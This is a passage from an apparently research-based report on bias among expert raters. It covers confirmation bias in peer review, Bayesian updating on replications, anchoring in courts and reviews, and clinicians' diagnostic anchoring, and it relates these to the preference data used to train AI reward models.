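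Javdani and Chang compared economists with different politics to separate deference from ideology. The less mainstream authors were mostly to the left of the mainstream ones. If those authors were simply less reliable, economists of every political view should have marked them down equally.

| Economist's own politics | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Left | −0.23 | −0.33 |
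| Centre | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| Right | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Far right | −0.36 | −0.39 |

The numbers are changes in agreement, in standard deviations, compared with agreement when a mainstream name is given. The effect of a less mainstream name grows steadily from left to right, while the effect of removing the name stays roughly level. Javdani and Chang conclude that the first effect mainly reflects ideology and the second mainly reflects deference to authority.

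This is good evidence that the economists were not all responding to the same facts about who is reliable, but it is weaker evidence that any one of them was being unreasonable. A left-wing economist may sincerely think that a Marxist colleague has a good record, while a right-wing economist may sincerely think the opposite. They couldn't both be right, but each would be using the name sensibly given what they believed. The participants were also volunteers, with a response rate of very roughly 15%, and they had little reason to think hard about their answers. However, Javdani and Chang found that people who finished the survey faster did not show a larger effect.

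### Preferences that only look like self-agreement

Referees may prefer one version of a paper for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The most familiar reason is that positive results are more interesting. People tend to respond more favorably to a paper reporting that a treatment works than to one reporting no difference, even if they had no opinion about the treatment.

In a study run in 2008 and 2009 and published in 2010, Emerson and colleagues tested whether reviewers at two orthopaedic journals favoured positive results. According to the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), 210 reviewers read one of two versions of an invented trial that differed only in whether the main finding was positive. Both versions contained deliberate errors. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive version, according to Global Family Doctor's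 *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also scored the methods section 7.53 in the no-difference version and 8.24 in the positive version, although the two sections were identical.

The effect on recommendations depended on the journal. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 71% recommended publishing the version that found no difference. At the second journal, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Seth Leopold, one of the researchers, told Science News that reviewers might reasonably find a paper with no difference less interesting, but that this shouldn't change how they grade its methods.

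This experiment can't establish confirmation bias, although people often cite it alongside Mahoney's as proof. Reviewers would behave this way if they expected the treatment to work, but also if they had no expectation and simply liked positive findings. Mahoney's comparison separates these explanations better because both of his main versions reported a clear effect of rewards, so a liking for positive results can't explain why referees preferred one of them.

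The size of the preference for positive results also varies. A later field experiment on submissions to a 2015 conference, described in Discover, found a smaller effect than most earlier studies did. The organisers were unusually committed to open science, so their referees may have known about publication bias and tried to avoid it.

Self-interest is another possible cause. In 2025 *Peer reviews of peer reviews* reported an experiment in which authors rated the quality of reviews of their own papers. On a seven-point scale, they scored reviews recommending acceptance about 1.4 points higher than reviews recommending rejection. They also gave the favourable reviews higher marks for understanding the paper, covering it fully, supporting their claims and being constructive. The ratings did not affect the reviewers or whether the papers were accepted.

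An author rating a review of her own paper is in much the same position as a user rating an assistant's reply to her own claim, so the experiment is a fairly close analogue of author-coupled labelling. The raters were all researchers. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from authors believing their papers were good and how much from enjoying praise. Either would push a reward model in the same direction, but only the first is self-agreement in the strict sense.

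### Psychologists who changed their minds

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), which tracked the beliefs of 1,096 psychologists. Each read summaries of up to three published findings that other laboratories were about to retest, and estimated the chance that each effect was real, meaning larger than a trivial size. Between 12 and 18 months later, the same psychologists read the results of the new tests and estimated the chance again.

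McDiarmid also used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate what each psychologist should have concluded. The calculation started from the psychologist's first estimate and assumed she trusted the replication.

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should lower confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication should raise confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

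When the new evidence counted against an effect, the psychologists' average confidence fell by more than half. They revised their views at least as much as they had predicted. Those who most wanted a finding to hold up lowered their estimates more than others did, mostly because they had started higher. Among people with the same starting confidence, they ended only very slightly higher, so they did not resist the evidence in any important way. In *Can scientists change their minds?*, a commentary on the journal version of the study, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) single out this result as encouraging.

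The psychologists still moved only about 60% of the way to the Bayesian estimate when their confidence should have fallen, and about 40% of the way when it should have risen. This looks more like anchoring on their first estimates than confirmation bias, because they also moved too little when the evidence supported the effect.

McDiarmid also looked for unequal scrutiny. Some of the psychologists rated the quality of each replication after seeing only its plan, and again after learning the outcome. If they had been protecting their beliefs, those most confident in the original effect should have become more critical after a disappointing result. One analysis found a slight tendency in this direction, but two others found nothing reliable. The data are consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the gap that Mahoney reported.

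The difference has several possible explanations. The replications came from large projects involving many laboratories, which had published their methods in advance, so the psychologists had less to object to. They could rate quality only as low, moderate or high, which is too coarse to register a small change of opinion. They had also recorded a rating before they knew the result, which may have discouraged them from changing it. Mahoney's referees, by contrast, saw the methods and results together in a short paper by an unknown author. Self-agreement probably affects ratings more when the evidence is thin and reviewers haven't committed to a view of its quality.

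### When an unexpected result is a reason for doubt

Sometimes it is obviously right to trust a study less because of what it found, even if this seems unfair. A writer in Discover gives the example of stepping on a scale and reading a weight of 1 kg. Anyone would conclude that the scale was broken, even without opening it up.

The same reasoning applies to research, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 5% chance that a claim is true. She also thinks that 70% of studies are sound. Sound studies report the truth 90% of the time, and unsound studies report it 50% of the time. She can't tell from the outside which studies are sound.

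A sound study reports that the claim is false 90% of the time if it is false and 10% of the time if it is true. She therefore expects a sound study to report "false" with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. An unsound study does so with probability 0.5. Out of 1,000 studies, she would expect the following:

| | Reports that the claim is false | Reports that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
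| Sound studies | 602 | 98 |
| Unsound studies | 150 | 150 |
| Share that are sound | 80% | 40% |

Given her existing beliefs, a scientist might estimate that a study has an 80% chance of being sound if it confirms her view and a 40% chance if it contradicts it. She can reach these estimates from the results alone without making a mistake. So a gap in quality ratings between welcome and unwelcome studies is not proof of bias in itself. Koehler's parapsychologists and sceptics could each defend some of their preference for agreeable results in this way.

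The scientist still has to change her mind as contrary studies accumulate. If the claim is true, a study has a 78% chance of reporting that it is true, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the claim is false, that chance is 22%. A contrary study therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5. One such study raises her estimate from 5% to 16%. If the studies are independent, a second raises it to 40%, a third to 70% and a fourth to 89%.

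This helps answer a question that Eidels (2023) asks in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*. If two scientists have spent their careers defending rival theories and both now obtain evidence for the same one, would the scientist whose theory has lost ground need more evidence to be convinced? In the example she would, because someone who began at 50% reaches 78% after a single study, while someone who began at 5% needs four studies to pass 78%. But both scientists should give the evidence the same weight, since each study multiplies their odds by the same factor.

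Eidels also describes a case in which initial doubt about a result turned out to be justified. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that 100 participants had guessed the future position of an erotic picture correctly 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Many psychologists didn't believe it, whether or not they could say what had gone wrong. A replication at ten sites, with 2,115 participants and 37,836 trials, later found a rate of 49.89%.

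### Why unequal scrutiny is harder to defend

The Bayesian argument works because the scientist can't see which studies are sound. An unexpected result is some evidence of hidden problems, such as a faulty instrument or a mistake in recording the data, but it is much weaker evidence about what she can read for herself. Mahoney's referees all read the same description of the methods, and so did the reviewers in the orthopaedic experiment. Whether a described procedure is adequate doesn't depend on how the study came out.

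The same applies even more clearly to visible errors in a paper. Eight children can't be divided evenly by three, whatever effect the rewards had. A referee may be reasoning well when she infers from a surprising result that something is probably wrong, but she is making a mistake if she overlooks a visible error because she likes the conclusion.

Looking harder at unwelcome studies is partly defensible. In the example, 60% of contrary studies are unsound, against 20% of confirming ones, so a referee with an hour to spare will find more problems by spending it on a contrary study. But she then has to remember that she hardly searched the confirming studies. If she treats "no errors found" as equally strong evidence of soundness for both kinds of study, her conclusions will be wrong.

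Mahoney's detection rates suggest how much biased refereeing could distort the published evidence. Suppose referees receive 100 papers that support their views and 100 that oppose them, all containing the same serious error, and reject every paper in which they notice it. If they notice it in 25% of the supporting papers and 71.4% of the opposing ones, 75 supporting papers would be left but only about 29 opposing ones. Later readers would find about five flawed papers supporting the referees' view for every two opposing it. They might reasonably take this as evidence for the view, without knowing that the referees' beliefs had produced the imbalance.

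MacCoun (1998), in a review of bias in the use of research, describes the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of "organized skepticism", which holds that scientists should scrutinize new findings strictly. Scientists who do this only for unwelcome results don't meet that standard.

Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, makes a similar distinction. She accepts that people are often reasonably good at weighing evidence they are given, but thinks they are worse at deciding what further evidence to look for and tend to stop once they have enough to support an explanation they like. Checking a paper for mistakes is also a search for evidence, so a referee can fairly weigh every problem they find and still be biased by where they looked.

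Another mistake is to count the same belief twice. Suppose the scientist marks a contrary study down to a 40% chance of being sound because she doubts its result. If she then uses that 40% to decide how much the study should change her mind, her doubt counts twice. Her estimate that the contrary view is right rises from 5% to only 9%, when it should rise to 16%. After three contrary studies in a row, it would be about 35% instead of the correct 70%.

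If she reads one contrary study and one confirming study, they should cancel out and leave her at 5%. If she counts her prior twice, she ends up at about 2%, more certain than before. An opponent who started at 95% and made the same mistake would end up at about 98%. Both would be more convinced after reading the same two studies, even if neither was dishonest or careless about any single step.

This gives a more useful test of bias than whether scientists prefer studies that agree with them. Javdani and Chang define unbiased updating as processing new information independently of one's prior beliefs. In the example, the correct method meets this definition because every reader multiplies the odds by the same 3.5, but the double-counting method does not, because the factor shrinks as the reader's doubt grows.

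### When the expert's belief is wrong

The argument so far assumes that 5% was a reasonable starting probability. Suppose the claim is true. Of 1,000 studies, 700 are sound, and 630 of those report that the claim is true, as do 150 of the 300 unsound studies. Of the 780 studies that contradict the scientist's view, 81% are sound, compared with 32% of the 220 that support it.

| | Scientist's estimate that the study is sound | Actual share if her belief is wrong |
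|---|---|---|
| Study confirms her view | 80% | 32% |
| Study contradicts her view | 40% | 81% |

She has followed Bayes' rule correctly, but her ratings of quality are now almost exactly backwards. Independent evidence would eventually correct her, since four contrary studies are enough to take her to 89%. But she has to see those studies, and the people who decide whether to publish them may share her view.

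An expert rater's job differs from a journal referee's. A referee is asked to judge whether the methods are good regardless of the result. A company that asks a physician which of two medical answers is better usually wants her to use what she knows about medicine. When an answer confidently contradicts something she has good reason to believe, she should suspect that it is wrong, so favouring the expected conclusion is a large part of what she is paid to do.

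She can still make the referee's mistake if she checks the references in one answer but not the other. The value of her judgment also depends on how good her prior beliefs are, which varies by topic. A single rating usually involves one pair of answers, with no later studies to correct her.

Bishop gives several examples of false beliefs that experts shared. For more than 1,000 years, anatomists included the *rete mirabile*, a network of arteries that sheep have but humans don't, in drawings of the human body because Galen had thought it important. In the early 1900s, at least 40 people reported seeing N-rays, which do not exist, and scientists wrote papers analysing them.

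More recently, researchers linked a gene called 5-HTTLPR to depression. They studied it for about 20 years and developed detailed accounts of how it worked and what it interacted with. A meta-analysis covering 450 studies then found no evidence of the link. Before that analysis, a psychiatrist comparing two model answers might well have marked down the one that denied the link, and most of her colleagues could have given the same rating for the same reasons.

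## Do reviewers and judges anchor on the scores and numbers they are shown?

An expert with no opinion on a question can still be influenced by the first answer she sees. Englich (2006) describes the best-known demonstration in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in court. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen 65 gave higher estimates, even though the number obviously came from a wheel.

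Later experiments found the same effect in judges' sentences. Trials with scientific reviewers have mostly not found it.

### Why would the first number matter?

The oldest explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment. A judge who hears a demand for a nine-month sentence starts at nine, moves down in steps, and stops at the first sentence that seems acceptable. If anything from four to seven months seems acceptable to her, she stops at seven, but she would have stopped at four if she had started at three and moved up.

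People may also assume that whoever mentions a number has a reason for it. A prosecutor knows the law, so a demand for nine months is some evidence that a sentence of about nine months is appropriate. A judge who moves towards nine months for this reason may be reasoning well.

Another explanation is selective accessibility. To decide whether nine months is too long, the judge first considers whether it could be right and thinks of facts that would justify it, such as earlier convictions. Those facts are still fresh in her mind when she chooses a sentence.

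None of these explanations is complete. If people adjust away from an anchor in steps, rushing them should leave their estimates closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 participants and did not find it. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was too high or too low. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, but a two-minute limit did not significantly increase this effect. That study was a fairly weak test, because people with the time limit answered faster but didn't report feeling more hurried.

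There is much better evidence that anchoring happens than there is about why. Inference can't explain why people anchor on numbers they know to be random. The memory explanation has some support from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), which found that incriminating arguments came to lawyers' minds more easily after a high sentencing demand than after a low one. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the theory's main findings, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified.

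### Reviewers and their own first scores

Many computer science conferences let authors reply to their reviews. Reviewers may then revise their scores, but few do. At one large conference in 2016, only 9.8% of reviews changed score. Reviewers might be anchoring on their first scores, but they might also think the replies were weak.

To separate these explanations, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, needed to know what score reviewers would have given if they had seen the new evidence from the start. They randomly split 108 researchers, nearly all PhD students, into two groups of 54 to review the same invented paper, whose main result was an animated graph. The control group saw the full animation, in which the paper's method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63. The experimental group saw a frozen frame in which the rating rose only to 2.23.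 After the experimental group submitted their reviews, the experimenter told them that the graph had failed to load, had them refresh the page, and invited them to revise their scores.

By then both groups had seen the same paper, but the experimental group had already scored it based on the weaker graph. If their revised scores were lower than the control group's, the earlier scores would be the likely reason. Blaming a technical fault mattered because reviewers might otherwise have marked the authors down for a careless mistake, which would look the same as anchoring. The participants also thought the study was about animated figures.

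| | First score | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of the evidence (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring on either score. Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, but the control group's scores were hardly any higher, so the small number of changes is not good evidence of stubbornness.

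The overall score is weak evidence, however. Liu and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the experimental group, counting ties as half. For the revised overall scores it was 50% (95% confidence interval 40% to 61%). For the first scores it was 59%, so even if reviewers had changed nothing, the result would have been inside that interval. The scores for strength of evidence are more informative. The chance fell from 64% for the first scores to 49% for the revised ones (interval 38% to 59%), so reviewers clearly did change these scores.

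Reviewers who lacked confidence in their reviews may have anchored more. Their revised overall scores averaged 5.62, compared with 6.15 for similar reviewers in the control group, but each group had only 13 such reviewers.

The control group shows what people conclude when they see all the evidence at once, and those conclusions can be wrong. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study revised their judgments too little compared with Bayes' rule, and reviewers in this experiment could do the same without differing from the control group.

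### Who speaks first

Other people's opinions might influence reviewers more than their own earlier scores. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways the rest. The trial covered 2,797 reviewers and 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. For about half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and the least favourable one to contribute next. For the others, they reversed the order.

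Not everyone complied, but the most favourable reviewer opened 53% of discussions in one group and 9% in the other. If the first speaker had extra influence, the conference should have accepted more papers from the first group. It accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. The difference could easily be due to chance, and herding would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

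This null result is much firmer than the one for reviewers' own scores. The confidence interval runs from 8 points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. The requests changed the opening speaker in fewer than half of the papers, so the effect of actually changing the speaker could be a little over twice as large, but it would still be small.

The trial doesn't show that reviewers ignore each other. The reviewers had all written their own reviews before the discussion and could read everyone else's, so the opening message may have added little new information. Their scores also moved closer together in both groups. Earlier studies cited by Stelmakh and colleagues found that discussion increases agreement within a panel but not between panels judging the same work, so consensus after a discussion is poor evidence that the panel is right. In another experiment, cited by Liu and colleagues, 47% of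 reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers.

### Citation counts and access codes

In *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers*, Bornmann, Ganser and Tekles (2023) compared the effects of relevant and arbitrary numbers on ratings. They emailed nearly 78,000 researchers and asked them each to rate the quality of a paper they had recently cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Only 1,153 completed the survey. Some saw the paper's citation percentile, which is the share of comparable papers with no more citations than it. Some saw a similar percentile for the journal, and some had to type in a random access code between 1 and 99. A control group saw no number.

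The access code made almost no difference. People with high codes gave an average rating of 76.0 and people with low codes 75.3. Papers from higher-impact journals averaged 77.6 and the others 75.5, a gap that was not statistically significant either, although a regression found a small effect. Only the paper's own citations produced a significant gap, with 79.0 for the more cited papers and 75.3 for the less cited ones.

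Each paper was shown with its true citation percentile, so higher ratings for highly cited papers don't necessarily mean that respondents anchored on citations. If better papers attract more citations, they would be rated higher even if nobody looked at the number. Bornmann and colleagues therefore checked the control group, where the link between citations and ratings was weaker and not statistically significant. They take this as a sign of anchoring but acknowledge that their design can't establish it, because the groups mostly rated different papers. The access code result is easier to interpret because those numbers were random.

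### Sentences and house prices

Effects were much larger in the courtroom experiments. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave 39 judges and prosecutors, averaging 13 years of experience, the file of a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The file included a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and participants were told that this number was random. They first said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

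To make the number appear random, the researchers had 52 junior lawyers roll dice that were loaded to give three or nine. Afterwards 79% said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but as a group they too gave longer sentences after rolling nine. In another experiment, a journalist asked 42 legal professionals whether the sentence in a rape case would be above or below either one year or three years. Those asked about three years gave longer sentences.

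An anchor can also pass from one expert to the next. Englich describes an experiment in which lawyers acting for the defence recommended longer sentences when the prosecutor demanded 34 months instead of 12. None said they had tried to accommodate the demand. When other legal professionals then acted as the judge, the prosecutor's demand influenced their sentences mostly through the defence's recommendation.

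Estate agents also seem to anchor on the numbers they are shown. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, the listed price of a house influenced professionals' estimates of its value. Using the listed price is partly reasonable, since sellers usually know something about their house, which makes the price more informative than a roll of the dice.

Later reviews support the courtroom findings but suggest that the original estimates of the effect were too large. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. High and low anchors produced decisions that differed by 0.91 standard deviations on average, or 0.62 after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. They call for replications of the original experiments. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*,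 provide some indirect evidence on valuations. Their meta-analysis covers 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept for it. Early studies found strong effects, and later ones found weaker, less consistent effects. The evidence is indirect because deciding what one would pay is a different task from estimating a market price.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the main results on the scale that Liu and colleagues used. Each figure is the chance that a judgment from the group with the higher number, or the more favourable opening, is higher than one from the other group, with ties counted as half. A figure of 50% means no effect. The figures for the survey and the courtroom experiments are approximate and assume bell-shaped distributions.

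| Who judged | What they saw or heard first | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 108 researchers (Liu and colleagues) | Their own first score, or none | 50% |
| Reviewers of 1,544 papers (Stelmakh and colleagues) | The first speaker's opinion | 48% |
| 297 citing authors (Bornmann and colleagues) | A random access code | 51% |
| 304 citing authors | The journal's impact | 54% |
| 292 citing authors | The paper's citations | 57% |
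| 39 judges and prosecutors (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack) | A demand described as random | 69% |
| 52 junior lawyers | A demand from loaded dice | 71% |
| 42 legal professionals | A journalist's question | 72% |

Low statistical power explains part of the disagreement between these studies. The experiment on reviewers' own scores could not have produced an overall effect of 70%, because reviewers who changed nothing would have produced only about 59%. The courtroom samples were also small, and the effect among the 39 judges and prosecutors was barely distinguishable from zero. But low power doesn't explain why the access code and the first speaker had so little influence, since those studies were much larger.

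Whether a number is relevant or arbitrary doesn't fully explain its influence either, since the access code and the dice were both arbitrary. A better explanation is that the lawyers had to compare the number on the dice with the sentence they were about to give, and both were in months, whereas nobody asked the citing authors whether their paper deserved more or less than their access code. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, supports this explanation. The average effect was large, but it was smaller or absent for numbers that people saw only in passing and for numbers from a different dimension. Random numbers also had less influence, so the dice result may be unusually strong.

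The source of the number probably matters too. Reviewers who had seen the frozen graph had a strong reason to abandon their first scores, because the evidence behind them was faulty. Judges had no such reason to dismiss the journalist's figure, and they had no earlier score of their own.

Finally, it is hard to say how many months a theft deserves. Experienced judges who read the same shoplifting file chose anything from acquittal to 15 months. The reviewers, by contrast, had a description of each score and had to justify each category score in a sentence, which may have made them less susceptible to an outside number. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) likewise note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that anchoring is robust in classic estimation tasks but inconsistent when people judge what they prefer.

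Good arguments do not reliably protect against anchoring, though. In another experiment Englich describes, participants could tell the defence's strong arguments from its weak ones, but the prosecutor's number still influenced their sentences, while the quality of the arguments had no effect.

### What a user's premise resembles

A premise in a user's prompt is most like the prosecutor's demand. It comes from someone else, it concerns what the rater has to judge, and she can hardly compare the answers without considering it. Like a triage note or a label pre-filled by a machine, it also reaches her before she has formed a view of the case. The access code shared only this last feature, so its lack of effect is little reassurance that a premise would not sway her.

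Suppose a user writes that recovery from a knee operation takes three months and asks for help planning it. One answer suggests four months and the other nine. A physician who anchors on three may find four more plausible, even if she would have said eight without seeing a number. If the user had written twelve, she might have preferred nine. In preference data this would look like a preference for agreeing with the user, because her choice changes with the user's number. Using an independent rater wouldn't prevent this, since the rater reads the same prompt.

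The comparison is limited because most premises are claims rather than numbers, and experts already know whether many of them are true. An agricultural economist who reads that Georgia grows the most peaches, for example, does not need to estimate anything. One of the two answers may also contradict the premise, as a defence lawyer contests the prosecutor's demand. In one of the shoplifting experiments, the prosecutor's demand stopped influencing sentences when the defence spoke first, but a user's premise always comes before the answers.

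None of these experiments asked experts to choose between two answers, so the results may not apply to such choices. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a theory in which an anchor changes how people use a numerical scale without changing what they believe. If an anchor does only that, a false premise might shift a physician's scores for both answers equally and leave her choice between them unchanged. But the premise could change her choice if it makes supporting evidence easier to recall or leads her to assume that the user has good information.

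Judges experienced in criminal law were more confident in their sentences than inexperienced judges, but the prosecutor's demand influenced both groups about equally. Englich reports no correlation between how certain judges felt and how biased they were. This courtroom evidence suggests that discarding ratings where the expert felt unsure would not remove the anchored ones.

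## Do clinicians hold on to the first diagnosis they are given?

A suggested diagnosis is more like most false premises in prompts than a number of months is, because it is a claim. Before examining a patient, clinicians often get a suggested diagnosis from a nurse, another doctor or the patient. In hospital records, these suggestions appear to change which tests clinicians order. Experimental results are less consistent, partly because a clinician can hold on to a diagnosis through anchoring, confirmation bias or sound judgment.

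### A few words at triage

In an emergency department, a triage nurse records the reason for each visit before a physician sees the patient. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients with heart failure who came in short of breath. In 4.1% of visits, the nurse's note mentioned heart failure as well as shortness of breath.

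Breathlessness can be a sign of worsening heart failure or of a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs that physicians need different tests to find. The researchers examined whether physicians looked for clots less often when the note mentioned heart failure. They compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for the patients' age, other illnesses and several risk factors for clots.

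| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Physician ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Physicians were about a third less likely to test for a clot when the note mentioned heart failure. The delay among patients they did test is less certain, because before adjustment it was only eight minutes and could have been due to chance.

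The later rows are based on few diagnoses. In the unadjusted counts, emergency physicians found a clot during the visit in 2 of 4,219 patients whose note mentioned heart failure and in 231 of 97,699 others. Within 30 days, the totals had risen to 43 and 1,081, so the physicians had caught about 5% of the eventual clots in the first group and 21% in the second. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the 5% represents only two people.

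### Did the note carry real information?

A note about heart failure could be a good reason to test less for clots. Patients with such a note had fewer signs of a clot. For example, 14% had a fast heart rate, compared with 21% of other patients, and 7% had low oxygen, compared with 13%. Patients with the note had also spent more time in hospital with heart failure over the previous year. A physician who never read the note would still have had reasons to order fewer clot tests for them.

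But these differences explain little of the gap in testing, which was 5.2 percentage points before the adjustments and 4.6 after. These patients were also diagnosed with clots within 30 days at almost the same adjusted rate as the others. If the note had been informative about clots, their rate should have been lower. The confidence interval includes rates up to about a fifth lower, but testing was a third lower.

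This is good evidence against the innocent explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Physicians order a test when their suspicion is strong enough, so a small real difference in risk could change many borderline decisions. The comparison also assumes that a clot diagnosed within 30 days was already there during the visit. Patients with worse heart failure may have developed more clots afterwards, perhaps during a hospital stay, which would hide a lower risk during the visit. But less testing may have left more clots undiscovered in this group, so their true risk may have been higher than it looks.

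Hospital records also leave out things a physician can see or hear, such as swollen legs or a patient coughing up blood. Ly and colleagues point out that a patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" may tell the physician the same thing. The physician might be reacting to the patient rather than the note. The difference matters if a hospital wants to redesign its triage forms, but much less for preference data, where the premise comes from the user anyway.

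The study's great strength is that it covers decisions physicians made about real patients without knowing that anyone would study them. Its weakness is that the notes were not randomly assigned. Replying to two critics in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agree that earlier work on anchoring used numbers and that controlled experiments on diagnoses would be useful.

### When researchers choose the suggestion

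Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) had already run such an experiment in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*. They gave medical interns six invented referral letters from family doctors. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two suggested a plausible wrong one, and two gave only the main complaint. The researchers varied which cases came with which kind of suggestion.

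Wrong suggestions did not make the 39 interns in the main analysis less accurate. Their average score was 0.51 out of 1 with a wrong suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.46 with none, and these differences could easily be due to chance. But the interns considered fewer alternatives after a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. When asked later which other diagnoses were possible, they listed an average of about 1.5 for letters with a suggestion and 1.85 for letters without one.

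Each intern received only two letters of each kind, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in accuracy. Results also varied a lot between cases. Interns did best on a case of twisted ovary when the letter suggested that diagnosis, presumably because many would not have thought of it otherwise. But they did best on a skin infection of the leg when the letter wrongly suggested a blood clot. With only 11 to 16 interns in each comparison, much of this variation is probably noise.

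The interns' inexperience may have protected them. Staal and colleagues suggest that beginners reason more deliberately because they have fewer remembered cases to match a patient against. They cite earlier studies in which wrong clinical information did reduce the accuracy of both experienced physicians and students. Experience doesn't seem to protect much against anchoring on a number. In *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, Liaw, Welsh and colleagues report that 124 medical providers and trainees anchored on a value from an earlier assessment, and that the effect did not vary significantly with level of training.

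Whether physicians keep a first diagnosis may depend more on how sure they are of it than on where it came from. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, asked 194 British family physicians to give a first diagnosis for two fictional patients and rate their certainty from 0 to 10. The physicians then read further findings that fitted the obvious diagnosis but were also consistent with others. They changed their diagnosis about half the time, and each extra point of initial certainty cut the odds of a change by about 20%. At that rate, the odds of a change for a physician who started at 8 would be about 40% of the odds for one who started at 4.

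Since the new findings were ambiguous, keeping the first diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. But in two further experiments, confident physicians also looked for less information and were less even-handed in judging what they found. Discarding ratings from unsure experts could therefore increase the share of ratings that are biased.

### What do clinicians ask next?

In experiments on information search, researchers can observe what clinicians do between their first and final diagnoses. Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students the case of a 65-year-old man who had taken too many sleeping pills and was often close to tears. They wrote the case so that most people would first diagnose severe depression, as 97% of the psychiatrists did, although the correct diagnosis was Alzheimer's disease.

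Participants then saw one-line summaries of 12 further pieces of information, six pointing to each diagnosis. They could ask for as many of the full versions as they liked, one at a time. Mendel and colleagues counted a search as confirming if it included more items for the participant's first diagnosis than against it.

| Type of search | Psychiatrists | Wrong at the end | Students | Wrong at the end |
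|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 13% | 70% | 25% | 63% |
| Balanced | 43% | 47% | 44% | 27% |
| Disconfirming | 44% | 27% | 31% | 26% |
| All | 100% | 41% | 100% | 36% |

The psychiatrists searched for confirming information about half as often as the students, although the difference was not statistically significant. Among the psychiatrists, those with less experience did so more often. Experience may make people search more fairly, but the psychiatrists' final diagnoses were no more accurate than the students'.

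The 70% error rate for confirming searches is based on only ten psychiatrists, seven of whom were wrong, though people often cite it as proof that such searches cause wrong diagnoses. The other 24 psychiatrists who were wrong had asked for at least as much evidence against their first diagnosis as for it. Most of the errors must therefore have come from something other than a one-sided search, such as giving too little weight to what they read or stopping too early. Participants who read six items or fewer were less accurate than those who read more.

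The experiment's design also made confirming searches look bad. The full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's disease and only weak evidence for depression, so participants who chose more depression items saw weaker evidence. If the man had been depressed, a confirming search would have done little harm. Participants chose items one by one, so some may have asked for more about Alzheimer's disease because they had already begun to change their minds.

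A much larger share of clinicians sought confirmation in two American experiments. For *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists’ Diagnostic Reasoning*, Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) recruited 149 licensed psychologists with an average of 18 years of experience. They read about a man whose symptoms could fit either alcohol use disorder or antisocial personality disorder, a lasting disregard for other people's rights. They ranked the possible diagnoses and then picked one of two questions to test the one they had ranked first. Of the 141 who picked a question, 92% chose the one that Neal and colleagues had classed as confirming.

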